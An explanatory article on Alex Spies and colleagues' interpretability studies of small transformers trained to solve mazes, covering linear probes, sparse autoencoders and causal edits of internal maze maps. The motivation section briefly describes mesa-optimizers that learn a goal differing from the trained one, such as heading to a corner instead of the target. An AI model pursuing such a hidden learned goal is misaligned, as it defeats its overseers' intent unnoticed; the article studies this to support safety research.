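# Alex Spies on world models and search inside maze-solving transformers

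## Who Alex Spies is and why his team trained transformers on mazes

Alex F. Spies is an AI safety researcher who specializes in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. He trained small transformers to solve mazes with Michael Ivanitskiy, an applied mathematician at the Colorado School of Mines, and collaborators from the online research program AI Safety Camp. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. They take in a sequence of units called tokens and predict the next one. The team wanted to know whether such a network builds an internal model of the maze in its input, and whether it searches for a route before it takes a step. So far they have much better evidence about the internal model than about the search.

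As of July 2026, Spies worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, on reducing deceptive behavior in the most capable models. According to his FAR.AI staff page, he took a PhD at Imperial College London on interpretable representations in neural networks, advised by Alessandra Russo and Murray Shanahan, and during it held a fellowship under Katsumi Inoue at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Russo, Shanahan and Inoue later co-wrote a maze paper with him.

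Spies was interested in what networks represent before he worked on mazes. Some researchers had hoped that networks would reason better about an image if they received it as a list of objects instead of a single block of features. Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022), in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, tested this with Slot Attention, a module that sorts an image into a handful of vectors, ideally one per object. The results were mixed. On a task that required applying a learned relation to a new pattern, a network called PrediNet scored 87% with ordinary image features, while a version adapted to object vectors scored only 73%. The adapted version scored 86% when given perfect object vectors, so much of the gap came from Slot Attention, which often missed objects. They also checked how simple the learned relations were by replacing the reasoning part of the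 network with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no tests. Pushing PrediNet to rely on fewer features made the trees smaller and improved its accuracy, but the trees still had many nodes, and the three judged the relations hard to interpret. Spies later used decision trees on the maze networks too.

The maze project was Ivanitskiy's idea. At AI Safety Camp, a research lead writes a proposal, recruits a team and steers the work, and the other members contribute a few hours a week. Ivanitskiy wrote the proposal *Understanding Search in Transformers* as a research lead for the 2023 camp, which ran from March to June according to *Maze Solving Transformer Models* by Can Rager, a member of the team. Spies was one of eight others who worked on the project.

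FAR.AI says Spies "led research on two AI Safety Camp projects", presumably the 2023 project and its 2024 successor, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*. Ivanitskiy was the project lead in both years, with Tilman Räuker and Spies named alongside him in 2024. FAR.AI's description is fair if it means that Spies directed a good part of the research, but he did not head either project.

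In the first of the two main papers, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reconstructed whole mazes from a network's internal values. The paper lists Ivanitskiy, Spies and Räuker as its primary contributors. Spies was first and corresponding author of the follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), in which the team altered internal values and changed the route that the network produced. Both papers appeared at workshops of major machine learning conferences, the first at NeurIPS in 2023 and the second at ICLR in 2025, according to ML Anthology's page *Räuker, Tilman*.

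### Why a maze

Some accounts of how advanced AI could go wrong assume a system that considers possible sequences of actions, compares where they lead and picks the one that best serves a goal. Training could produce such a system with the wrong goal. Alignment researchers call a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one it was trained on. The team explained this motive in a forum post, *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), arguing that the problem would be easier to solve if researchers understood how networks search internally. (The two names are the forum handles of Räuker and Rusheb Shah.) In the comments, Rager gave an example using a maze. If the target were always in the top right corner during training, a network could learn to go to that corner rather than to the target,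 and nobody would notice until the target moved.

Ivanitskiy had already tried to find search in a larger network, a transformer trained on human chess games, while at the AI company Conjecture. The project proved too ambitious, partly because it was not clear what "finding search" would mean. Mazes are more manageable because their solutions are known, a computer can generate as many as training requires, and anyone can see at a glance whether a path is right. The team acknowledges in its 2024 proposal that methods from toy models are hard to apply to large language models.

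The team says a network performs *search* if it explicitly considers possible future steps while deciding on the next one. A *heuristic* is a learned shortcut, such as a memorized solution to a pattern that recurs across mazes. tilmanr and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and warn that a sophisticated search may be hard to tell from a crude heuristic that is good enough.

A maze in their post shows why simple shortcuts can fail: a network that always stepped toward the target would not solve it. The maze is a six-by-six grid, with cells labeled by row and column, counting from zero. The route starts at (0,0) and must reach (3,2). After three steps, it forks at (2,1). One branch leads to (3,1), right beside the target, but a wall separates the two cells and the branch soon ends. The correct branch first leads away from the target, to (2,0), and reaches it twenty steps after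 the fork.

In his 2023 proposal, Ivanitskiy argued from this observation that if a transformer reliably picks the right opening move when two look plausible, it must in some sense have already solved the entire maze. The argument is persuasive for a maze without loops, where a wrong turn puts the target out of reach unless the path doubles back. But it doesn't establish how the network found the answer. A procedure that blocks off dead ends until only the route remains would also produce the right opening move, without ever comparing possible futures.

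Search also requires a *world model*, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the task, in this case which cells connect to which. There is no agreed definition of the term, and Spies and colleagues use a demanding one that also requires the representation to have a causal effect on what the network does. This matters because a researcher may be able to read the maze out of a network's internal values even if the network doesn't use that information. A world model that the network does use is a *causal world model*. Having one doesn't mean that a network searches, since it could use an accurate map and still choose each step by a rule of thumb.

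### Generating mazes of different kinds

The team needed control over the mazes used to train and test their networks, so they built a Python package called maze-dataset. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), including Spies, describe it in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. A user chooses the grid size, the number of mazes and a generating algorithm, and the package picks two connected cells at random and computes the shortest path between them. Filters can then remove duplicates and mazes whose paths are too short or whose endpoints are too close together.

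Variants of randomized depth-first search generated most of the training mazes. This algorithm builds mazes and has nothing to do with what the network does. It starts in one cell with every wall in place, then repeatedly picks a random unvisited neighbor, opens the passage and moves there. When no unvisited neighbor is left, it backs up to the last cell that still has one and continues from there until it has visited every cell.

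Each cell except the first joins the maze through exactly one new passage, so a finished maze of *n* by *n* cells has *n*² − 1 connections. Because the algorithm only opens passages into unvisited cells, no loop can form. Two different routes between the same pair of cells would make a loop, so there is exactly one route without backtracking between any two cells.

The package offers other generators, which differ in just these properties:

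| Generator | How it builds a maze | Loops | All cells reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized depth-first search | Wanders into unvisited cells and backs up when stuck | Never | Yes, unless the user limits it |
| Wilson's algorithm | Takes random walks and erases any loops in them | Never | Yes |
| Percolation | Opens each possible connection independently with probability *p* | Possible | Not guaranteed |
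| Depth-first search with percolation | Opens a connection if either method would open it | Possible | Yes, if the depth-first maze reaches every cell |

This variety is useful because a shortcut can look exactly like search as long as the mazes stay the same. Changing one property at a time while controlling the rest may make the shortcut fail. The package stores the generator and its settings with each dataset so that researchers know exactly what they changed.

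*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) used the package to test two networks that were not transformers. Both had been trained on mazes without loops. The researchers varied the test mazes in several ways, including opening each remaining wall with a set probability, which introduces loops. The abstract of a January 2026 talk on the work, listed under *Talks and presentations*, reports several kinds of failure and evidence that at least one network may have learned to fill in dead ends. That rule always works on mazes without loops, but it can stall on a maze with a loop because the cells around the loop are not dead ends, so the rule does not block them.

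### Turning a maze into tokens

The package can output a maze as a picture, but a transformer of this type takes a sequence as input. The smallest useful example is a two-by-two grid. Suppose the depth-first algorithm starts at (0,0) in the top left, moves right to (0,1), down to (1,1) and left to (1,0). It has now visited every cell, so it stops. The maze has three connections, and a wall remains between (0,0) and (1,0). In this example, the route's origin is (0,0) and its target is (1,0).

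With the special markers written out in words, the training sequence looks like this:

```
list start     (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ;  (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ;  (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ;     list end
origin start   (0,0)   origin end
target start   (1,0)   target end
path start     (0,0)  (0,1)  (1,1)  (1,0)   path end
```

The target lies directly below the origin, but there is a wall between them, so the path takes three steps to go around it. The sequence doesn't list walls, so the network has to infer them from missing connections.

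Each grid position is a single token, and nothing in the token for (0,0) marks it as a neighbor of (0,1). The order of the list does not show which positions are close together either, because the package shuffles the connections by default. The network therefore has to learn the grid's layout during training. The package also numbers the positions so that a small maze uses the same tokens as the top left corner of a larger one, which lets researchers test a network on mazes smaller than the ones it trained on.

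The researchers train the network to predict the next token in complete sequences, which include the path. To test it, they give it everything up to the marker that opens the path. The network then generates one token at a time, adding each to the sequence, until it outputs the marker that ends the path. No rule stops it from jumping through a wall or naming a cell on the far side of the grid, so if its path follows the maze, it learned to do that from examples.

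Each connection takes four tokens: two cells, the connector between them and a semicolon. The list for the two-by-two maze therefore has twelve tokens between its opening and closing markers. A fully connected six-by-six maze without loops has 35 connections, which take 140 tokens, and a seven-by-seven maze has 48, which take 192. This regular pattern makes the networks easier to study, since every fourth token in the list is a semicolon. But in some tests, opening extra passages to change the type of maze also lengthens the input, so a network that fails on the new maze may be failing because of the length.

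### What happens inside the transformer

The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which has 512 entries in the models of the 2024 study. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and the layers pass information to one another through it.

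Each layer has several *attention heads*, which work in parallel to move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, but not to later ones, and copies information mainly from the positions with large weights. In the two-by-two maze, the semicolon after the first connection comes one token after (0,1) and three tokens after (0,0). A head that copied from both positions could record at the semicolon that these two cells connect. Another component of each layer then processes every position separately.

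After the last layer, the network turns the final vector at the current position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in these experiments the highest-scoring token becomes the next output. The first token of the path is easy because it only repeats the origin. After that, the network has to select a direction at each fork. Any information it has computed about the maze by then is somewhere in the vectors its layers have produced, and researchers can inspect all of them.

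## What can be read out of the networks: the 2023 study

For *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, the team trained two networks, nicknamed hallway and jirpy, and looked for representations of the maze in their internal values without changing those values. Hallway has about 1.2 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in 6 layers with 4 attention heads each. It trained on three million mazes without forks, so it mostly had to learn to follow a corridor. Jirpy has about 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers with 16 heads each. It trained on five million mazes that were more varied, including some with forks, so it also had to learn to choose between branches.

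A table in the paper's appendix swaps the parameter counts of Jirpy and Hallway. The paper's text gives them correctly, as does the poster *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues. A rough calculation is consistent with the text. A standard transformer layer has about 12*d*² parameters, where *d* is the length of the residual vector. Jirpy has 12 layers and 256-entry vectors, which gives about 9.4 million parameters. Hallway has 6 layers and 128-entry vectors, which gives about 1.2 million.

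### How well the networks solved mazes

The team tested each network on samples of 256 mazes. On six-by-six depth-first mazes, jirpy's path was exactly right 82.4% of the time and reached the target 99.2% of the time. On seven-by-seven mazes, it reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.3% of its paths were exactly right and only 29.7% consisted entirely of legal steps. In more than two-thirds of the seven-by-seven mazes, jirpy reached the target by crossing a wall or making some other illegal move.

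The table gives percentages for both networks, with hallway before the slash and jirpy after it:

| Test mazes | Path exactly right | All steps legal | Target reached | First step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, no forks | 38.3 / 38.7 | 54.3 / 53.5 | 87.1 / 64.5 | 71.5 / 66.4 |
| 6×6, depth-first | 24.2 / 82.4 | 37.5 / 84.0 | 94.5 / 99.2 | 67.2 / 86.7 |
| 6×6, depth-first with percolation | 24.2 / 70.7 | 49.6 / 87.1 | 92.6 / 100 | 66.4 / 84.4 |
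| 7×7, no forks | 36.3 / 52.7 | 50.8 / 59.8 | 87.1 / 80.5 | 70.3 / 70.3 |
| 7×7, depth-first | 36.7 / 29.3 | 41.4 / 29.7 | 76.6 / 98.4 | 65.6 / 60.2 |
| 7×7, depth-first with percolation | 17.6 / 21.1 | 74.2 / 26.6 | 28.9 / 98.4 | 66.8 / 54.3 |

With samples of 256, chance alone can move a score by up to about six points either way, so the small differences mean little.

A network that stepped from the origin to a random open neighbor would get the first step right a little over half the time, because a six-by-six maze without loops has 35 connections among its 36 cells, or just under two open neighbors per cell on average. Jirpy's first-step score of 86.7% on six-by-six depth-first mazes is far above that baseline, though it doesn't show how the network selects the step. Its score on seven-by-seven depth-first mazes, 60.2%, is much closer to the baseline.

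Jirpy had never trained on a maze that densely filled more than a six-by-six area, so its failure on larger ones could come from the new layout, the longer input or both. According to the poster, the team later trained networks that encoded token positions differently, and these did much better on mazes longer or shorter than those in training.

On six-by-six mazes with percolation, which can contain loops, jirpy's paths were legal in 87.1% of cases and always reached the target, but only 70.7% were exactly right. Some of that gap may not reflect real mistakes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a maze with loops can have several shortest paths but their package lists only one, so a network could find an equally short route and still be marked wrong.

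Hallway did poorly even on mazes without forks, where only 38.3% of its paths through six-by-six mazes were exactly right. When the team gave it a correct path up to a random point, it predicted the next token correctly 93% of the time, but its first step was right only 71.5% of the time. The first step can be wrong even without forks, because a path that starts in the middle of a corridor can go in either direction.

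### Decoding a whole maze from one token

The team used linear probes to test whether jirpy represented the maze internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen fact from a network's internal vectors while the network itself stays fixed. In this study, the team trained each probe to detect whether a particular cell had a wall on a particular side.

The team read all these facts from the residual stream at a single token, the marker that opens the path. By then the network has received the entire maze. Call the vector at that token **r**. For each cell *c* and each of the four directions *d*, training produces a probe **p** of the same length, and the rule is:

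**predict a wall on side *d* of cell *c* if p(*c*, *d*) · r > 0.5, and an opening otherwise.**

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Suppose the vectors had only three entries, with **r** = (0.2, 1.0, −0.4) and **p** = (0.5, 0.6, 0.1). The dot product would be 0.10 + 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.66, so the probe would predict a wall.

A probe this simple cannot compute the maze's layout, because it can only take a weighted sum of the entries in one vector. Before the first layer, that vector holds almost nothing about the particular maze, since every prompt ends with the same marker. The attention heads must have moved the information there from the connection list.

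The team tested the probes on 15,000 mazes. The probes worked best at layer 2 and got worse in later layers. The team wrote on the poster that they could "faithfully decode the full maze" from this one vector. The poster shows several reconstructions, which the team described as "not cherry-picked", with missed walls in one color and invented walls in another.

How impressive the accuracy is depends on what guessing would achieve. The paper points out that probes on the edge of the grid have an easy job, since the outer walls are always there. Some illustrative arithmetic for a fully connected six-by-six maze without loops shows how much this matters:

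- There are 36 cells with four sides each, so there are 144 probes.
- Of these, 24 concern outer walls, and always predicting a wall gets them all right.
- The other 120 concern the 60 places where two neighboring cells could connect, each seen from both sides. The maze has 35 connections, so always predicting an opening is right for 70 of the 120.
- This strategy gets 94 of the 144 right, or about 65%, without looking at the maze.

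The best networks the team trained exceeded 90% probe accuracy, and Jirpy had the highest. An overall accuracy of 90% would mean about 88% on the inner probes, where guessing gets 58%. Jirpy's internal vector therefore contained a lot of information about the particular maze.

Even so, 90% accuracy would leave about 14 of the 144 predictions wrong in an average maze, and a single mistaken wall can cut off the correct route. The decoded map may be less accurate than whatever jirpy uses to solve mazes. A linear probe can detect only information that is encoded linearly at the tokens it is applied to, so the network could hold a more accurate map in another form or at other tokens.

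### Signs of maze structure elsewhere in the networks

The team also looked at the token embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to tokens before the first layer. In jirpy, the distance between two cells on the grid correlated with the distance between their embeddings, a structure the network must have learned during training. But an embedding is the same in every maze, so it cannot encode where the walls are in a particular one. A network could also learn this structure because neighboring cells often appear side by side in the training data.

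The team used *direct logit attribution* to find out which parts of hallway select the next step. Logits are the scores a network gives to possible next tokens. Each head adds its result to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much a single head directly raises or lowers each score. This calculation leaves out any effect the head has by changing what later layers do.

In hallway, the team found what they called *adjacency heads*, which raised the scores of cells connected to the current position. Such a head would help a network stay inside the corridor. In the abstract of the workshop proceedings version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for these heads "preliminary" and say only that they may play a role in computing valid paths.

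The adjacency heads came from hallway, the network in which the team found no clear linear representation of the maze, so this finding is not part of the evidence for a map. A head could find legal steps without a complete map by finding the current cell in the connection list and raising the score of the cell listed beside it. If hallway does something like this, a network can avoid crossing walls one step at a time without ever representing the whole maze in one place.

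For jirpy, the team used the Tuned Lens, a method from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) by Nora Belrose and colleagues. It estimates what a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An older method, the logit lens, applies the network's final scoring step directly to the intermediate vector. This often fails because early layers can store information in a different form from the last layer. For the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The Tuned Lens first applies a small translation, trained separately for each layer, and gave sensible predictions at earlier layers.

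The team had jirpy generate 50 paths and measured, at every layer, how much probability the lens gave to neighbors connected to the current cell and to neighbors behind a wall. After layer 2, probability shifted toward the connected neighbors, and the shift grew stronger in later layers. The largest changes came at about the layers where the linear probes worked best.

That timing is what one would expect if jirpy built a map early and then used it to rule out illegal steps. It is also compatible with two processes running side by side. The probes read the vector at the marker that opens the path, but jirpy chooses most of its steps at later tokens. At those tokens, it could use the map at the marker or draw on the connection list instead. The Tuned Lens cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

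### When the maze becomes decodable

Networks sometimes improve abruptly on unseen examples late in training, which researchers call *grokking*. Earlier work had linked grokking to the formation of structured internal representations, so the team saved copies of both networks at many points during training and fitted a new set of probes to each copy.

In jirpy, the maze became easier to decode during the periods when performance improved fastest. Hallway never developed a clear linear representation of the maze. The paper fairly calls these results "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representations play a causal role. A map that formed long after jirpy had learned to solve mazes could hardly explain the skill, and the results rule out that timing. But many things improve together when a network learns quickly, so the map may be a by-product.

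The contrast with hallway suggests that a network doesn't learn a map of the maze if its training only requires following corridors. The poster goes further, listing among its takeaways that world models "don't form in transformers which only need to follow paths". A comparison of two networks can't establish that. Hallway was trained on different mazes from jirpy, but it also had half as many layers, about an eighth as many parameters and internal vectors half as long. A fairer test would train two networks of the same size, one on mazes with forks and one on mazes without.

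These two networks were among many that the team trained with different settings and for different lengths of time. Five performed well and allowed the probes to decode the maze with more than 90% accuracy. The probes worked best at layer 2 in four of them and at layer 3 in the fifth. Networks that solved mazes badly often developed a representation in later layers, where probe accuracy never passed 80%. By the arithmetic above, 80% would still mean 76% on the inner walls of a six-by-six maze, which is well above guessing, so these networks may have had a partial map.

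Some networks did well even though the probes could not decode the maze. The poster sums up the pattern as "Not all transformers form linear world models (but the best ones do)". The exceptions leave open whether a network needs a map of this kind at all. They may have stored the maze in a form that linear probes miss, or at a different token. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear probes did badly at decoding whether each piece was black or white, but worked well at decoding whether it belonged to the player about to move. The exceptions may also have solved mazes without ever needing the whole maze in one vector.

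### Why readable information may go unused

Information can be readable in a network without the network using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found an example in a vision transformer trained to count objects in an image. The study trained probes on the network's internal vectors and also swapped vectors between images with different numbers of objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, but swapping those vectors had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count from the same patches much less accurately, but a swap could change the answer from one object to two.

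The mismatch can also be partial, with a probe picking up some of what the model uses along with much that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this with a probe for truthfulness in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a few active features out of many. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

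The same could be true of jirpy's map. Jirpy's heads may gather the connections at one token because later layers use them there, or as a side effect of some other computation. The probes would be equally accurate either way. The poster lists "Do the structures we find play a causal role?" among its open questions. To answer it, the team had to change the map inside a network and see whether the path changed. Spies and colleagues later wrote that this had been difficult to do with linear probes in the earlier work, and they used sparse autoencoders instead.

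## What happens when the internal maze is changed: the 2024–25 study

For *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, the team trained new networks and found internal features that each represented a single connection in the maze. They switched these features on or off without changing the prompt, and checked whether the route changed to fit the altered internal maze.

### Stan and Terry

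The team trained many networks and studied two, nicknamed Stan and Terry, that were the best performers of their kind. Each has six layers, 512-entry vectors and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. The training mazes had no loops. Some filled a five-by-five area and others covered a six-by-six area more sparsely, all within a seven-by-seven grid, so every cell's token appeared during training.

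Stan and Terry encode token order differently. Stan uses a *learned position encoding*, a table with one vector for each place in the sequence. The network adds this vector to the vector of the token in that place. The table has 512 vectors of 512 entries each, a total of 262,144 parameters, which is exactly the difference between the two networks' parameter counts. Training only improves the vectors for places that the training sequences reach, so the later vectors stay close to useless.

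Terry uses a *rotary position encoding*. To decide how much weight to give an earlier token, an attention head compares a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector from the earlier one (the key). Rotary encoding first rotates both vectors by angles that grow with their positions in the sequence. The effect of position on the comparison then depends only on *m* − *n*, where *m* is the query's position and *n* is the key's. A head that has learned to attend three tokens back can therefore do so at position 200 as well as at position 20.

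This difference matters when a maze has more connections than those in training. The team tested all its trained networks on such mazes, and only the ones with rotary encoding could generalize at all.

### How the networks gather each connection

In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attended from each semicolon to the token one or three positions back, where the two cells of the preceding connection are listed. Spies and colleagues concluded that these heads were building a map for later layers to use, with one connection stored at each semicolon.

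Stan's heads split the grid like a chessboard. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Neighboring cells are always of opposite types, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. One head mostly attended to the even cell and another to the odd cell. The third usually divided its attention between the two, but sometimes attended to the odd cell in place of the second head. Terry's heads were less neatly divided, and each seemed to specialize in even or odd cells within certain regions.

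Stan's pattern broke down after about the hundredth token, where the heads instead attended five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the *previous* connection. The connection list for a full five-by-five maze without loops ends at about the same point, since its 24 connections take 96 tokens. Stan may have had too little training on later positions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The attention patterns suggest where the networks store each connection, but not how they encode it. To find out, the team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network's residual stream just after the first layer.

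An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a vector **x** into a much longer list of feature activations, **z**, most of which are zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

**(squared difference between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (penalty for active features),**

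where λ sets how strongly training favors using few features.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the SAE has three feature directions: *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the vector exactly as 3*a* + 4*b* or as 5*c*. The penalty is lower for 5*c*, which needs only one feature. If *c* is the direction the network uses to represent some fact, the SAE has found it without anyone specifying the fact in advance.

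A linear probe, by contrast, needs labeled examples of the fact it should detect. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each SAE feature stands for.

The maze SAEs had 2,048 features, four times the number of entries in the vectors. On average, about 21 were active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. To check that the SAEs had not lost anything important, the team replaced the networks' vectors with the SAEs' reconstructions. Their measure of output error stayed at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. Replacing the vectors with zeros raised it to 8.61 for Stan but only to 8.52 for Terry, so the check is weaker evidence for Terry. Terry also produced the same route in an example maze when it ran on the reconstruction.

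### Which features stand for which connections

The team first tried comparing the features active in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because changing a connection can also change the correct route, and therefore any features that represent the route.

For each connection, they then collected 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without, and trained a decision tree to tell the two groups apart using only the SAE features at the relevant semicolon. The features the tree tested were the ones that distinguished the groups. The SAE had found the features without labels, but the team used labels to pick out the useful ones.

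In Terry, a single feature encoded each connection almost perfectly. Stan used two features per connection, one specific to that connection and a generic one that appeared with all of them. The same kind of code appeared in a second SAE trained on Stan. The team speculates that it arose because Stan didn't fully separate information about position from information about the maze.

The most common kind of feature the SAEs found in both networks was more diffuse and harder to interpret than the connection features.

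The team also uses the two-part code to explain why earlier attempts to edit the map with linear probes failed in networks with learned position encodings. A probe gives a single direction for each fact, so pushing the vector along it would disturb the generic feature as well as the specific one. This is plausible for Stan. But the probes in the 2023 paper read jirpy's vector at the marker that opens the path, not at the semicolons, and jirpy may not use the same code at that marker. Comparing probe edits with SAE edits on the same network, at the same tokens, would test the explanation directly.

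### Do the heads and the features agree?

The heads and the SAE features came from separate analyses, so the team checked whether they represented the same map. They calculated what Stan's three heads would write at a semicolon for each connection and compared its direction with that of the SAE features. The directions matched very closely, but only after the team combined each specific feature with −0.6 times the generic one. They chose that number to maximize the match, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice.

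The second check needed fewer assumptions. At the semicolon after a connection, the team replaced one head's output with its average output when the connection was absent, using 500 examples. If the head helped build the connection's feature, replacing its output should change the feature's activation. In Stan it did, and the heads affected the same parts of the grid that their attention patterns had suggested. In Terry the replacements also had notable effects, but the team found no clear pattern in what each head did.

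### Changing a connection inside the network

The two-by-two maze from earlier, where the route from (0,0) to (1,0) takes three steps around a wall, shows how an edit works. To open the wall internally, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the first layer on the unchanged prompt.
2. Use the SAE to rewrite the vector at each of the three semicolons as features.
3. Switch on the feature for (0,0)–(1,0) at all three semicolons.
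4. Turn the features back into vectors and run the other five layers.

If the network uses this map, it should now go from (0,0) to (1,0) in one step, even though the prompt still has a wall between those cells.

The team did this in full-sized mazes, with 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value it had reached in a small dataset. They made this change at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network behaved as though the connection had been added or removed.

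Adding openings to the internal maze worked in both networks. For example, switching on Terry's feature number 250 made the network act as if there were an opening between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, switching on the specific features worked in 35% of cases. Damage alone would rarely produce the route that suits one particular new opening, so these results are good evidence, of a kind the 2023 study lacked, that the features help determine the route.

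The edits were mostly less effective when the team set every added feature to the same value, 10. A single value is unlikely to suit both networks, because one of Terry's connection features reached only about 4.7 in the examples that activated it most, while Stan's feature for the same connection reached about 12.

The scores don't measure side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which SAE edits improved the targeted safety behavior but worsened unrelated abilities. A simple test for mazes would be to add connections far from the route and check that the route stays the same.

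### Is it really easier to add a connection than to remove one?

The team reports that additions were consistently more effective than removals. They suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But the two kinds of edit differed in other ways that could explain the difference in effectiveness.

Removing a connection from a maze without loops either leaves the route unchanged or cuts off the target. To test a removal, the team therefore had to start from a prompt with an extra connection that created a second route to the target. In the two-by-two example, the prompt would list all four connections and the shortest route would take one step. Switching off (0,0)–(1,0) should then make the network take the three-step route instead.

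Stan failed on mazes with the extra connection in the prompt even before the team removed any features. The failure of every removal in Stan therefore doesn't show whether removing a feature works, so the comparison relies only on Terry.

The removal prompts were also unlike Terry's training mazes, because they contained a loop and the training mazes had none. The team counted only mazes that Terry had solved correctly before the edit, but it may still have processed these less reliably than ordinary mazes. For additions, the prompt was an ordinary maze, but the edit created a loop in the network's internal version of it.

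Additions are also much larger changes than removals, which may be why they succeed more often. An addition writes the new connection at every semicolon, using the feature's highest observed value, so a maze with 24 connections gets 24 strong copies. A removal in practice changes only one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. It also leaves the connected cells in the prompt, where later layers could read them directly.

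No ordinary prompt would produce so many copies of one connection, and such unnatural states can make an edit harder to interpret. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal values outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The additions show that Terry can respond correctly to a connection feature, but their success rate may not reflect how strongly Terry relies on that feature in ordinary mazes.

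A fairer comparison would use a network trained on mazes both with and without loops, so that both kinds of prompt were familiar. The team could also add a connection at just one semicolon, or remove one from the cell tokens as well as the semicolon. Until someone runs such a test, the asymmetry may come from these particular edits rather than from how transformers use maps.

### Why Stan could use a connection that it couldn't read

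Stan failed when the team added a connection to the prompt but sometimes succeeded when they added one internally. Its position encoding explains this well. A connection added to the prompt takes four tokens, which shifts everything after it to positions that Stan had little or no training on. An internal edit adds the same information without lengthening the sequence.

At least some of Stan's difficulty with longer mazes therefore comes from reading the prompt, not from using a map with more connections. In the abstract, the team goes further and says that models can "reason about mazes" with more active features than appeared in training. For Stan, the evidence is a 35% success rate with one added connection, a modest extension. The result is still useful because a researcher who saw only Stan's failures on longer prompts might wrongly conclude that it had no usable map.

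In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a similar gap in a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. When tested on much longer trips than those in training, it made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, although the taxi's current intersection could still be read from its internal values with 99% accuracy. The network had learned the map well but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, because the signal for the current intersection had weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

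### How far to trust sparse autoencoders

Spies and colleagues argue that SAEs are generally better than linear probes for finding world models, because researchers using SAEs don't have to assume in advance what form the world model takes. Later research on other networks only partly supports this view.

The most encouraging result for SAEs comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used them to steer a language model toward chosen topics. SAEs had previously done worse than simple alternatives on a benchmark called AxBench. They did much better when Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using labeled data, in this case the tags users had given to Stack Exchange posts, but prompting the model still worked better. The maze study similarly used decision trees to choose features, which may be one reason its edits worked.

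Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) are more skeptical in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they captured about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, they compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts constrained to random values. The partly random versions did just as well at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

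Accurate reconstructions and successful edits are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found a network's real features. The maze study has more support than most, because the true connections are known and the attention heads provide further evidence. A partly random SAE would still have been a valuable control, because a semicolon's vector after one layer may be so simple that many methods could find the connection in it.

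Another concern is that a second SAE might not find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". The team's second SAE for Stan did find the same two-part code, which is reassuring, but features that look alike may not do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, recommends testing separately whether removing matched features has the same effect on the output. For Stan, that would mean repeating the edits with the second SAE.

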